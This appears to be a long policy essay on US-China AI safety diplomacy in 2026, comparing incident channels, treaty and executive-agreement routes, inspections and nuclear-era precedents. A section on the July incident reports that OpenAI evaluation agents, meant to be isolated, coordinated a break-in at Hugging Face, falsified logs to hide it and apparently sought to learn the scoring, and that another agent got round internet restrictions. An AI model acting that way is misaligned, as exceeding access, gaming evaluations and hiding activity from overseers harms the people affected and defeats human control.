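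An American Treasury official said on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing, and the September announcement came about five months later. The published American text on AI is three sentences long. After Chernobyl, governments adopted a full legal convention in about the same time.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that shocks, more than years of debate, have driven the governance of new technologies. Its examples include the Cuban missile crisis, Chernobyl and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. It credits the scandal with giving momentum to the European Union's data protection law, but the EU adopted that law in 2016, two years before the scandal broke. The list also leaves out shocks that did not lead to agreements.

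The timing is better evidence, because the Trump administration had shown little interest in AI talks for more than a year and changed its attitude within weeks of Mythos appearing. The United States feared what the models could do, and Geopolitechs suggests it also had a competitive reason to want Chinese safety checks. If Washington delayed American models for safety reviews and Beijing did not do the same, Chinese companies would catch up.

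### What is working?

| Announcement | What was known by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Scope and operation still unclear |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent said on 10 November that he expected it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent described the understanding on television |

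After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other of incidents. That is weaker than the White House's wording in September. The same article says a new joint body on trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, but mentions no comparable meeting of officials on AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would first have to decide which operations count as major.

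The hotline opened 71 days after the superpowers signed the 1963 agreement. At that pace, a channel for AI incidents agreed on 26 September would open on 6 December. But the 1963 agreement had an annex on cable routes and equipment, and the leaders already knew what kind of emergency the line was for. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for telling each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission.

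Even a working channel would not be verified restraint. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) describes the September steps as confidence-building measures that lack verification and enforcement, but gives historical reasons to value them. The United States used the hotline to avoid miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union later added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which have also handled cyber crises since 2013. President Barack Obama used the link in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election.

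The first addition took 24 years, though, and such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its forces that a European agreement called for. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes binding AI commitments with China, argues in *AI Dialogue with China* that the hotline was valuable for talking during crises, not for producing treaties. That seems right about the hotline's purpose, but it does not rule out using a new dialogue to prepare limits if both governments send people able to discuss them.

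Asia Society doubts that crises can speed agreement up yet. In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing advanced models but has no regulatory power, while the security agencies have more power but less experience with such tests. Beijing has no evaluator with clear authority either. In its briefing, Asia Society expects the process to take "at least" one to two years, which from June 2026 means mid-2027 to mid-2028 at the earliest. It would probably produce some combination of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with subjects such as cybersecurity and biological misuse. A crisis might persuade both presidents to create the missing offices, but those offices would still need staff.

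The next chance to add something is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trade may take up much of their meeting, since their tariff truce expires on 10 January. Britain will take over the G20 presidency in Miami, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants rich countries to agree on an AI "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, he will probably avoid any substantive move in Miami and begin private talks instead.

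### How long did the July attack restrain anyone?

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is the closest thing so far to a test of whether incidents lead to restraint. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to VOA, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

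OpenAI responded by pausing some of its work. It announced on 18 August that it had stopped training aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). On 3 September, 52 days after the attack ended, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

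On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The problem recurred on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent in training got round the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time it made the restart conditional on having better safeguards in place. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,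 WSJ reports* (2026).

Incidents did lead to restraint, and the first round lasted weeks. Its short length does not make it a failure, because the companies paused to repair particular controls and had a reason to resume once they thought they had repaired them. OpenAI's wider pause in September suggests either that repeated incidents have a growing effect or that the first repairs were poor. In both rounds each company chose what to stop and when to start again, so a rival government could not have relied on these pauses.

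The attack's effect on diplomacy is harder to judge. The two governments announced the incident channel less than eleven weeks after the attack, but they had been discussing such a channel since the spring, so at most the attack helped. The Straits Times reported that Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails at the September summit, so the attack had not persuaded him to favour limits.

### An "AI Chernobyl"

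Perhaps these incidents were too small. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI and wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024, expect a much worse one. They told the podcast host Liron Shapira about an "AI Chernobyl", an accident that frightens Trump and Xi into negotiating a slowdown. In Jeremie Harris's example, a rogue AI incident leaves 93 million people without power for a month and two million die. He expects Trump to meet Xi directly afterwards and to need proof that China really stops. He says the technology to verify that with confidence does not exist today, so the brothers want the United States to prepare tools for enforcing a deal before the accident.

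The Chernobyl accident offers some support for the idea that crises speed agreement up. Gorbachev later said that it had changed how he thought about nuclear weapons, and twenty months afterward he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let inspectors into Soviet missile bases. But negotiations on those missiles had begun in 1981, and Gorbachev had wanted cuts before the accident. The agreements that came directly from Chernobyl dealt with reporting accidents and helping the victims.

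An AI disaster might also come too late to help, especially if timelines are short. Suppose the chance of one is 30 per cent a year, and leaders then need nine months to reach an agreement, about as long as they took to reach the test ban. If an intelligence recursion starts in twelve months, the disaster has to happen in the first three, and the chance of that is about 9 per cent. If the recursion is eight years away, the chance of a disaster early enough rises to about 92 per cent. The chance of an agreement is lower in both cases if some disasters don't lead to one. The danger probably also grows as AI agents become more capable, so a disaster would be more likely near the end of the period than at the start.

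If a disaster happened during a two-month takeoff, even the five months that governments took to reach agreement after Chernobyl would be too long. Only matching announcements, like those the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1991, would be fast enough.

Leaders might also blame each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that a channel would have to deal with both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The victim may not be able to tell which has happened. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If the agents had shut down a Chinese hospital instead, Beijing would have traced the attack to an American company while Washington still had nothing to report. AI can also mislead governments directly. War on the Rocks mentions a false,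 AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, during American military operations against Iran.

A disaster that one side blamed on the other would give both a reason to race. Bessent already makes a similar argument. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen meeting he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on Chinese companies that use American chips in overseas data centres.

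According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese analysts find it hard to trust safety proposals from a country that is tightening such restrictions, and doubt that an American promise would survive a change in domestic politics. A panicked American request to stop training, made while the United States was ahead, would probably strengthen those doubts. Beijing might think differently if the disaster had killed Chinese citizens, or if a Chinese model had caused it.

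If both leaders wanted to stop, each could order their country's companies to shut down the largest training runs within days. Bush and Gorbachev could act that quickly on nuclear artillery because neither would have lost much if the other had secretly kept some. But after an AI disaster, a government that secretly kept one large training run going might gain a decisive lead, so each government would soon need proof that the other had stopped.

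## Are executive agreements faster than ratified treaties?

If Trump and Xi agreed to limit AI, their governments would still have to put the limit into legal or political form. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, which can take months to get and may never come. An executive agreement, which the president concludes without that vote, can come into force as soon as both sides sign it. But in the nuclear cases, most of the time went into reaching an agreement, and an executive agreement mainly saves time after that.

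### Four American routes

| Form | Who approves it in the United States | Binding in international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | ABM Treaty, 1972 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority in both houses | Yes | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | Hotline agreement, 1963 |
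| Political commitment | The president | No | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

The legal scholar Julian Nyarko notes in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) that almost no country besides the United States has two separate procedures for making binding agreements. International law treats the three binding forms alike, so China would receive the same legal promise under any of them.

Congress can approve an agreement after the president has negotiated it, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement, but more often it authorises a whole class of agreements in advance. Either way, a majority in both houses is needed, and opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. That is close to the 67 votes a treaty needs when every senator votes.

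A president who acts alone must rely on powers he already has, such as command of the armed forces. Most scholars think these powers cover far fewer subjects than the treaty power. Even so, presidents use executive agreements much more than treaties. Nyarko counts 524 executive agreements in Obama's first term, while the Senate approved 19 treaties in Obama's two terms.

A political commitment can be as detailed as a treaty. The Iran deal ran to more than 100 pages with its annexes. But a government that breaks such a commitment does not break international law.

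### Would a cap on AI training need a vote in Congress?

A 1961 law, now section 2573 of title 22 of the US Code, restricts what a president can promise about weapons. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Policy formulation*, no action may "obligate" the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except through the treaty power or a further act of Congress. Before Congress added the words about military significance in 1994, the law applied even to minor limits.

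It is unclear whether a cap on AI training would count. Private companies do most of the training, largely for commercial products, and a model that writes software for banks is not an armament in the ordinary sense. But the armed forces use AI too, and a cap on everyone's training would limit what they could build or buy. The reason for the cap would also matter. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to restrain superintelligence partly because it might cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. A president who defended a cap on those grounds would struggle to convince Congress that it had no military significance.

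The law's current wording covers actions under an act of Congress, so a president might claim that it does not restrict his own constitutional powers. *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, said Congress had wanted to prevent presidents from limiting arms on their own, and the president's claim would go against that purpose.

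A political commitment avoids the problem because it does not legally bind the United States. President George H. W. Bush scrapped thousands of nuclear weapons in 1991 without asking for a vote. A president could similarly announce that American companies would stay below a training threshold as long as Chinese companies did, provided he had some way to make the American companies comply.

### Approval in Beijing

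Under a Chinese law of 1990, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties that address major political questions or conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many other agreements. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months and follows the Communist Party's leadership, so formal approval could come soon after Xi decided he wanted it. But China can also leave a treaty unratified for decades, as it has with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it signed in 1996.

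Most of the delay would probably come earlier, while Chinese agencies settled their position. Asia Society lists eight bodies with a stake in AI talks, including the internet regulator, the foreign ministry, the security ministries and the army, as well as new technical networks. The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* concludes that a treaty proposed by the campaign group ControlAI would probably struggle in China because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

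### SALT I took two routes

SALT I allows an unusually direct comparison because it produced two agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day but that took different routes through Congress. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses for approval by joint resolution. The State Department explained in its letter to Nixon that the Interim Agreement took this route because it was a temporary measure until the two countries could negotiate a fuller treaty.

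The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously on 21 July 1972, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*, and the full Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2 on 3 August, 69 days after the signing. Congress did not finish acting on the Interim Agreement until 30 September, 127 days after the signing.

The agreement that needed fewer senators therefore took almost twice as long to approve. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep more launchers. The administration replied that the United States led in other areas, such as multiple warheads and bombers, but Jackson was not persuaded. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, according to an article in the Congressional Record (1972). Congress eventually added his request that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union. The comparison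 isn't a fair test of the two procedures, because the Interim Agreement was also more controversial than the treaty. But it does show that a president can't count on a quick vote just because he needs fewer senators.

Even a quicker vote on only one of the agreements would not have brought it into force sooner. Article VIII of the *Interim Agreement* (Federation of American Scientists, 1972) required the two governments to exchange their acceptances of it at the same time as their ratifications of the ABM Treaty. They did so on 3 October 1972.

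The wait made little difference, because both countries had agreed to observe the limits from the day of signing. The Soviet delegation offered this on 6 May, and the Americans accepted on 20 May. The ban on starting new silos applied from 1 July, three months before the agreement came into force.

Nixon's lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel thought this standstill was legal under the 1961 law, though they admitted that "a technical argument to the contrary could be made." They reasoned that Nixon was asking Congress for approval, and that the standstill only prevented either country from undermining the agreements in the meantime. The defense secretary had already suspended work on a missile defense site in Montana.

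A president could use the same method for AI but would have less power over the work he wanted to stop. The government was paying for the site in Montana and could cancel the contracts, but it does not pay for most AI training runs.

### Which stage took longest?

The table compares how long talks and approval took for the main nuclear agreements. Nobody signed the Iran deal, so the table uses the dates when it was announced (July 2015) and when its main terms took effect (January 2016).

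| Agreement | Form in the United States | From opening of talks to signature | From signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Treaty | 4 years 9 months | 2 months |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Treaty | 2 years 6 months | 4 months |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Both houses | 2 years 6 months | 4 months |
| SALT II, 1979 | Treaty | 6 years 7 months | Never |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | 6 years | 6 months |
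| START I, 1991 | Treaty | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Treaty | 2 years 8 months | Never; the Senate rejected it after 3 years |
| New START, 2010 | Treaty | 11 months | 10 months |
| Iran deal, 2015 | Political commitment | 1 year 5 months | 6 months |

Every agreement that came into force took longer to negotiate than to approve. START I took so long to come into force because the Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, leaving its strategic weapons in four countries.

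New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, is the strongest argument for avoiding the Senate. Negotiators finished quickly because they could draw on START I's definitions and fifteen years of inspections. The Senate then took more than eight months to approve the new treaty, by 71 votes to 26, after Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. START I had expired in December 2009, and although the two governments could keep to its limits voluntarily, neither could inspect the other's missile bases for the fourteen months until New START took effect. An AI agreement that depended on inspectors would have the same problem.

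The larger danger of the treaty route is that the Senate may never approve the treaty. In October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect every secret test or keep its weapons reliable without testing. The Senate never voted on SALT II, but both governments said they would observe its limits, and the United States did not openly exceed them until November 1986, more than seven years after it was signed. That was longer than the Interim Agreement's full term. However, because SALT II was never ratified, the Soviet Union did not have to dismantle the roughly 250 launchers and bombers it had above the treaty's limits. An unratified agreement seems better at stopping new construction than at removing what already exists.

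Obama made the Iran deal a political commitment. Asked why it was not a treaty, his secretary of state, John Kerry, told Congress that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Congress still had 60 days to review the deal, and its opponents could not get the 60 Senate votes they needed to force a vote on rejecting it. Iran spent much of the six months before the deal took effect removing centrifuges and shipping out uranium, while inspectors checked the results.

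If AI talks moved at SALT's pace and led to a signature in June 2029, a sole executive agreement or a political commitment could take effect that month. A treaty would take effect in October 2029 if approval took as long as it did for the ABM Treaty, or in April 2030 if it took as long as it did for New START. Avoiding Congress would save four to ten months, but the talks themselves would take thirty. Even the faster route would be too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect. The time saved would matter more if a crisis or earlier preparation had already shortened the talks.

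A treaty may also take longer to negotiate. The president needs terms that 67 senators will accept, which may mean harder bargaining with the other side. The table cannot show how much time this adds.

### Which promises last?

The usual argument for treaties is that they last longer than executive agreements. Nyarko tested this on 7,966 treaties and executive agreements from the State Department's lists for 1982 to 2012, estimating how likely each kind was to drop off the list in a given year. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after he allowed for other differences between the agreements. He thinks this is because a president who spends months winning over the Senate shows other governments that he takes the promise seriously.

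The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019) criticised Nyarko's use of an agreement's lifespan to measure commitment. An agreement may be short because the parties meant it to be. The Interim Agreement was due to last five years and the ABM Treaty had no end date, but that does not mean Nixon was less committed to the Interim Agreement. The title of a reply by Swaine, *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, suggests a similar distinction between strength and long life. Most of the agreements Nyarko studied also had nothing to do with arms, so his result is only a rough guide to how long an AI limit would last.

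Withdrawal can be easy even from a treaty. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required, without asking the Senate. The Interim Agreement had the same notice period, though both houses of Congress had approved it, rather than the Senate alone. Koremenos, cited by Nyarko, found withdrawal clauses in about 70 per cent of a random sample of international agreements. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argues that presidents would find it harder to leave an agreement that both houses had approved, though others dispute this.

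Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in May 2018, less than three years after Obama concluded it. The deal required no notice, so the withdrawal took effect the day he announced it. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits on enriched uranium the following year.

Notice would be especially valuable for AI. Six months is three times as long as a two-month takeoff, so a country whose rival gave notice would have time to respond before the rival started a recursion, provided the rival waited out the six months. A government that expected a recursion to give it a decisive advantage might accept a reputation for breaking treaties. The two countries could also get this benefit without a treaty by writing a notice period into a political commitment.

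Even a long-lived agreement could become useless if its compute thresholds never changed, because better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold every year. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, mentions a possible solution from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. An AI treaty could likewise leave its thresholds to a technical body, so that the Senate would not have to vote on every change. Senators might reasonably want to limit that body's authority.

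### Who can let inspectors into a data centre?

An AI incident channel does not need a vote in Congress. The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union came into force when they signed it. In May, a senior administration official told reporters that the "formality" of the U.S.-China AI channel was yet to be determined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

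Inspecting private data centres is harder because the Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot remove that protection. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if an owner refused to let them in. Courts have made exceptions for closely regulated trades such as gun dealing and mining. Congress might bring AI within such an exception by creating a licensing system, but no court has had to decide how much inspection the exception would then allow, especially if the inspectors worked for China.

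The Chemical Weapons Convention is a close precedent because it lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Senate approved it in April 1997, days before it came into force. Congress did not pass a law allowing inspections with the owner's consent or a warrant, and setting out how to protect trade secrets, until October 1998. Inspectors did not visit American chemical companies until 2000. The United States took even longer to bring into force an agreement that gave the IAEA more access to its civilian nuclear sites. It signed the agreement in 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the necessary law in 2006, and it came into force in January 2009.

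In both cases, domestic law and regulations took years that are not counted in the time between signature and Senate approval. An executive agreement would not by itself avoid this work. The Iran deal avoided it because only Iran had to open its sites, whereas a deal between the United States and China would presumably open sites in both countries.

Inspectors would get access faster if companies consented than if Congress had to require it. From 1988, Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory in Utah owned by Hercules, a private company that depended on government contracts. Leading AI companies also want to sell to the government, and a president could make access for inspectors a condition of those sales. A company that refused could keep inspectors out until Congress acted, and one leading developer's refusal might be enough to make China doubt the arrangement.

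### Could an AI treaty pass the Senate?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed leading arms-control negotiators for *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty is "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it.

The voting record supports their pessimism about ordinary times. Just over a third of senators can block a treaty, and New START was much less ambitious than a limit on AI would be. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, told the Los Angeles Times in May that "almost no" American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. But senators would probably vote differently after the kind of disaster the brothers expect. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19 less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The brothers' objection also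 applies only to agreements that need two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress could instead approve an agreement by joint resolution, as it did with the Interim Agreement.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants a treaty anyway. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he calls for an enforceable ban on AI that improves itself without human training, with monitoring of the leading laboratories. He also wants checks on data centres to see what their chips are doing, according to CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China*. He has written to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI asking whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental body under such a treaty.

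According to VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026), Khanna concedes that a treaty is unlikely soon and for now proposes a working group of experts from both countries. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the committee, doubts that China would honour an agreement. Some people who favour competing hard with China are more open to a treaty. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told Congress that the United States should outcompete China but might need a treaty on superintelligence, if the two countries could verify it.

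The R Street Institute worries that the Treasury, which has led the talks with China, will negotiate binding commitments because they look like achievements at a summit. An executive agreement would make that easier than a treaty because it would not need a Senate vote.

Trump's position may matter more than the Senate's. On the morning he met Xi in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly where it was, and that China did too. A president who does not want a limit will not use any of the four routes. If he or his successor decides to seek one, passing the inspection law could take longer than the vote on the agreement, but Congress could pass that law before the two governments agree on anything.

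## Can limits be agreed in advance and held ready?

Governments could prepare more than an inspection law before they agree on a limit. They could do technical groundwork, such as designing monitoring equipment, without promising to use it. They could write a draft text and keep it until both sides wanted it. They could sign a framework agreement, which creates institutions and procedures and leaves the limits to later agreements called protocols. Or they could sign a conditional agreement, whose limits take effect only if a defined event, the trigger, occurs. Governments have tried all four, and each saved time at a different point.

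### Groundwork by scientists

In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs spent seven weeks in Geneva designing a network of about 180 listening posts to detect nuclear explosions. Diplomats began test-ban talks ten weeks later. By January 1959, American scientists had new data showing that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. The Soviet delegation suspected that the data were an excuse to back out of the agreed design and at first refused to discuss them. The experts' work helped the talks start quickly, but the diplomats then fought over a first estimate as if it were final.

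A second effort went better. In July 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing group of seismologists, more than seventeen years before talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in 1994. The group worked out how countries could pool their seismic records and ran large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Negotiators based the seismic part of the treaty's monitoring network on this work. The group took eight years to reach its first large trial. If it had started with the talks and worked at the same pace, that trial would have come in 2002, six years after the treaty opened for signature, though a group under pressure might have been faster. The treaty has never come into force, but its network detected North Korea's six nuclear tests, the first in 2006.

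IFP wants the US government to begin similar work on AI. Its model is Project Vela, which the Pentagon's research agency started in 1959 to find ways of detecting nuclear tests. The first two Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. By IFP's count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. IFP proposes a consortium of government, AI companies and philanthropists that would give engineers access to expensive hardware and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

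IFP also proposes a contest in which each team would get a small cluster of chips, run real AI work on it and sign a mock agreement with the other teams. Prizes would go to teams that broke the agreement without getting caught, or that proved another team had broken it. This would test the wording of an agreement as well as the equipment. IFP warns that without better verification, governments that wanted to slow a few dangerous activities might have to stop AI development altogether.

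The AI company employees who called for pacing in July also want this groundwork. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, the day they published it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

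The letter asks only for preparation, so it could attract people who disagree about how great the danger is. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi counts this among the letter's strengths. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the letter was still too soft. He doubted that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the signatories want time for, would do much against a superintelligence that was improving itself. Support also varied between companies. According to one count that thezvi quotes, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

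*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026), written by the organisers of another initiative, argues more broadly that governments, AI companies and security experts should shape the technology together before today's choices restrict what they can do later.

### A text on the shelf

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had deployed them there. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on all countries not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, after the American and Soviet governments had each said they did not intend to. That December the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles for space. In June 1966 the two governments submitted draft treaties that drew on these texts, and by December they had agreed on one. The treaty came into force in October 1967.

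Those negotiations took six months, two years less than SALT I. The existing texts helped, and so did the subject, because a bomb in orbit had few advantages over one on a missile and neither country had to give anything up. The treaty does not provide for inspections of satellites. Within a few years the Soviet Union had deployed a missile that could put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. The US government did not call this a violation.

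*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all at MIRI, is an unusually complete draft of such limits for AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Running at 40 per cent of capacity, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because these would weaken its compute limits.

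Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for an agreement does not exist. They want the text ready in case world leaders suddenly become alarmed, and they describe a staged version that would start with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also argue that governments should not plan to pause later, because chips will have spread further by then. And once developers have trained an AI that can automate research, inspectors will have to control how people use it as well as what they train.

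However, a draft agreement goes out of date while it is held ready. MIRI published its thresholds in November 2025. If two governments signed them unchanged in June 2029, and algorithms had improved threefold a year in the meantime, a training run at the upper limit would achieve what took about 50 times as much compute in November 2025. At the tenfold yearly rate that IFP considers possible, it would achieve what took nearly 4,000 times as much. Scher and colleagues say governments could change the thresholds before and after signing.

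Beijing may also distrust a text that Americans wrote. After Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace in September, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily compared their plan to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list (quoted in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA). Beijing would probably be more likely to accept a draft that Chinese experts had helped to write.

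### Limits that governments can adjust

The best precedent for adjustable limits is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chemicals called CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying this layer. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework that called for research and cooperation but set no limits. Formal talks on a protocol opened in December 1986, and governments signed it nine months later. It required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

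Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits on chemicals it already covers without another round of ratification. They try to reach consensus but can vote if that fails. The new limits bind every member six months after official notice, including those that voted against them. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members did both at a meeting in London in June 1990. The tighter limits took effect about eight months later, and the amendment about twenty-five months later. In 1992 members again tightened limits without ratification, moving the end of CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to 1996.

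The quick procedure can change the numbers in existing limits but cannot add new categories. Industry replaced many CFCs with HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and members did not agree to limit HFCs until 2016. An AI protocol of this kind could lower a compute threshold within months, but covering a new method that used little compute would require a slow amendment. A framework also does not guarantee useful limits. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which did not come into force until 2005.

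A Chinese proposal also calls for adjustment. Liu Chong directs a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has links to China's Ministry of State Security. He argues that AI changes too quickly for governments to fix one red line between safe and dangerous systems, so they should raise or lower their response as the danger changes. He wants the two countries to begin by agreeing on how much independent action by an AI is dangerous, what counts as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training, according to Newspim (2026), a Korean news agency that credits the South China Morning Post. Neither country would have to share its core technology, and the arrangement would continue even if their rivalry got worse.

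Liu does not speak for the government, and he wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks. But his list includes stopping training, which Beijing has not accepted. Official attitudes may be shifting a little. jacquesthibs reports that in November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown.

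Somebody would have to keep the common terms up to date. An article in China-US Focus suggests a joint committee of officials and outside experts to keep an updated list of danger signs, such as AI agents that seek power or act against people. The arrangement could begin as a framework without limits, as the ozone convention did.

### Agreements that wait for a trigger

Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, the United Nations lifted its sanctions, but any country taking part could report that Iran was seriously breaking the terms. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters could not use their own vetoes to protect it. Britain, France and Germany made such a report on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The Council had taken three and a half years,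 from December 2006 to June 2010, to build up the original sanctions.

Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The United States had tried to use the same trigger in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and nearly every other Council member rejected the attempt. A trigger can save years of bargaining only if the text makes clear who may use it, and even then governments may not comply. The Iranian trigger also restored a punishment, whereas an AI trigger would have to make the parties themselves stop something valuable.

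AI companies already make if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, the developer must have a stated safeguard in place before going further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, American and Chinese companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges its own compliance, so a rival cannot rely on these commitments.

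IFP would apply the same form to government policy. If automated AI research crossed an agreed risk threshold, the policy would give companies incentives to move chips and researchers into safety work, protection against misuse, or products for customers. IFP says AI might still improve much faster under this rule than it does now. That makes the rule easier for companies to accept, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks AI is already improving too fast.

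### One conditional agreement worked through

The agreement below is an illustration, which nobody has proposed in this form. Its parties are the United States and China.

| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer's models improve at 2.5 times the pace of the year before October 2025, or its AI starts large training runs without human approval |
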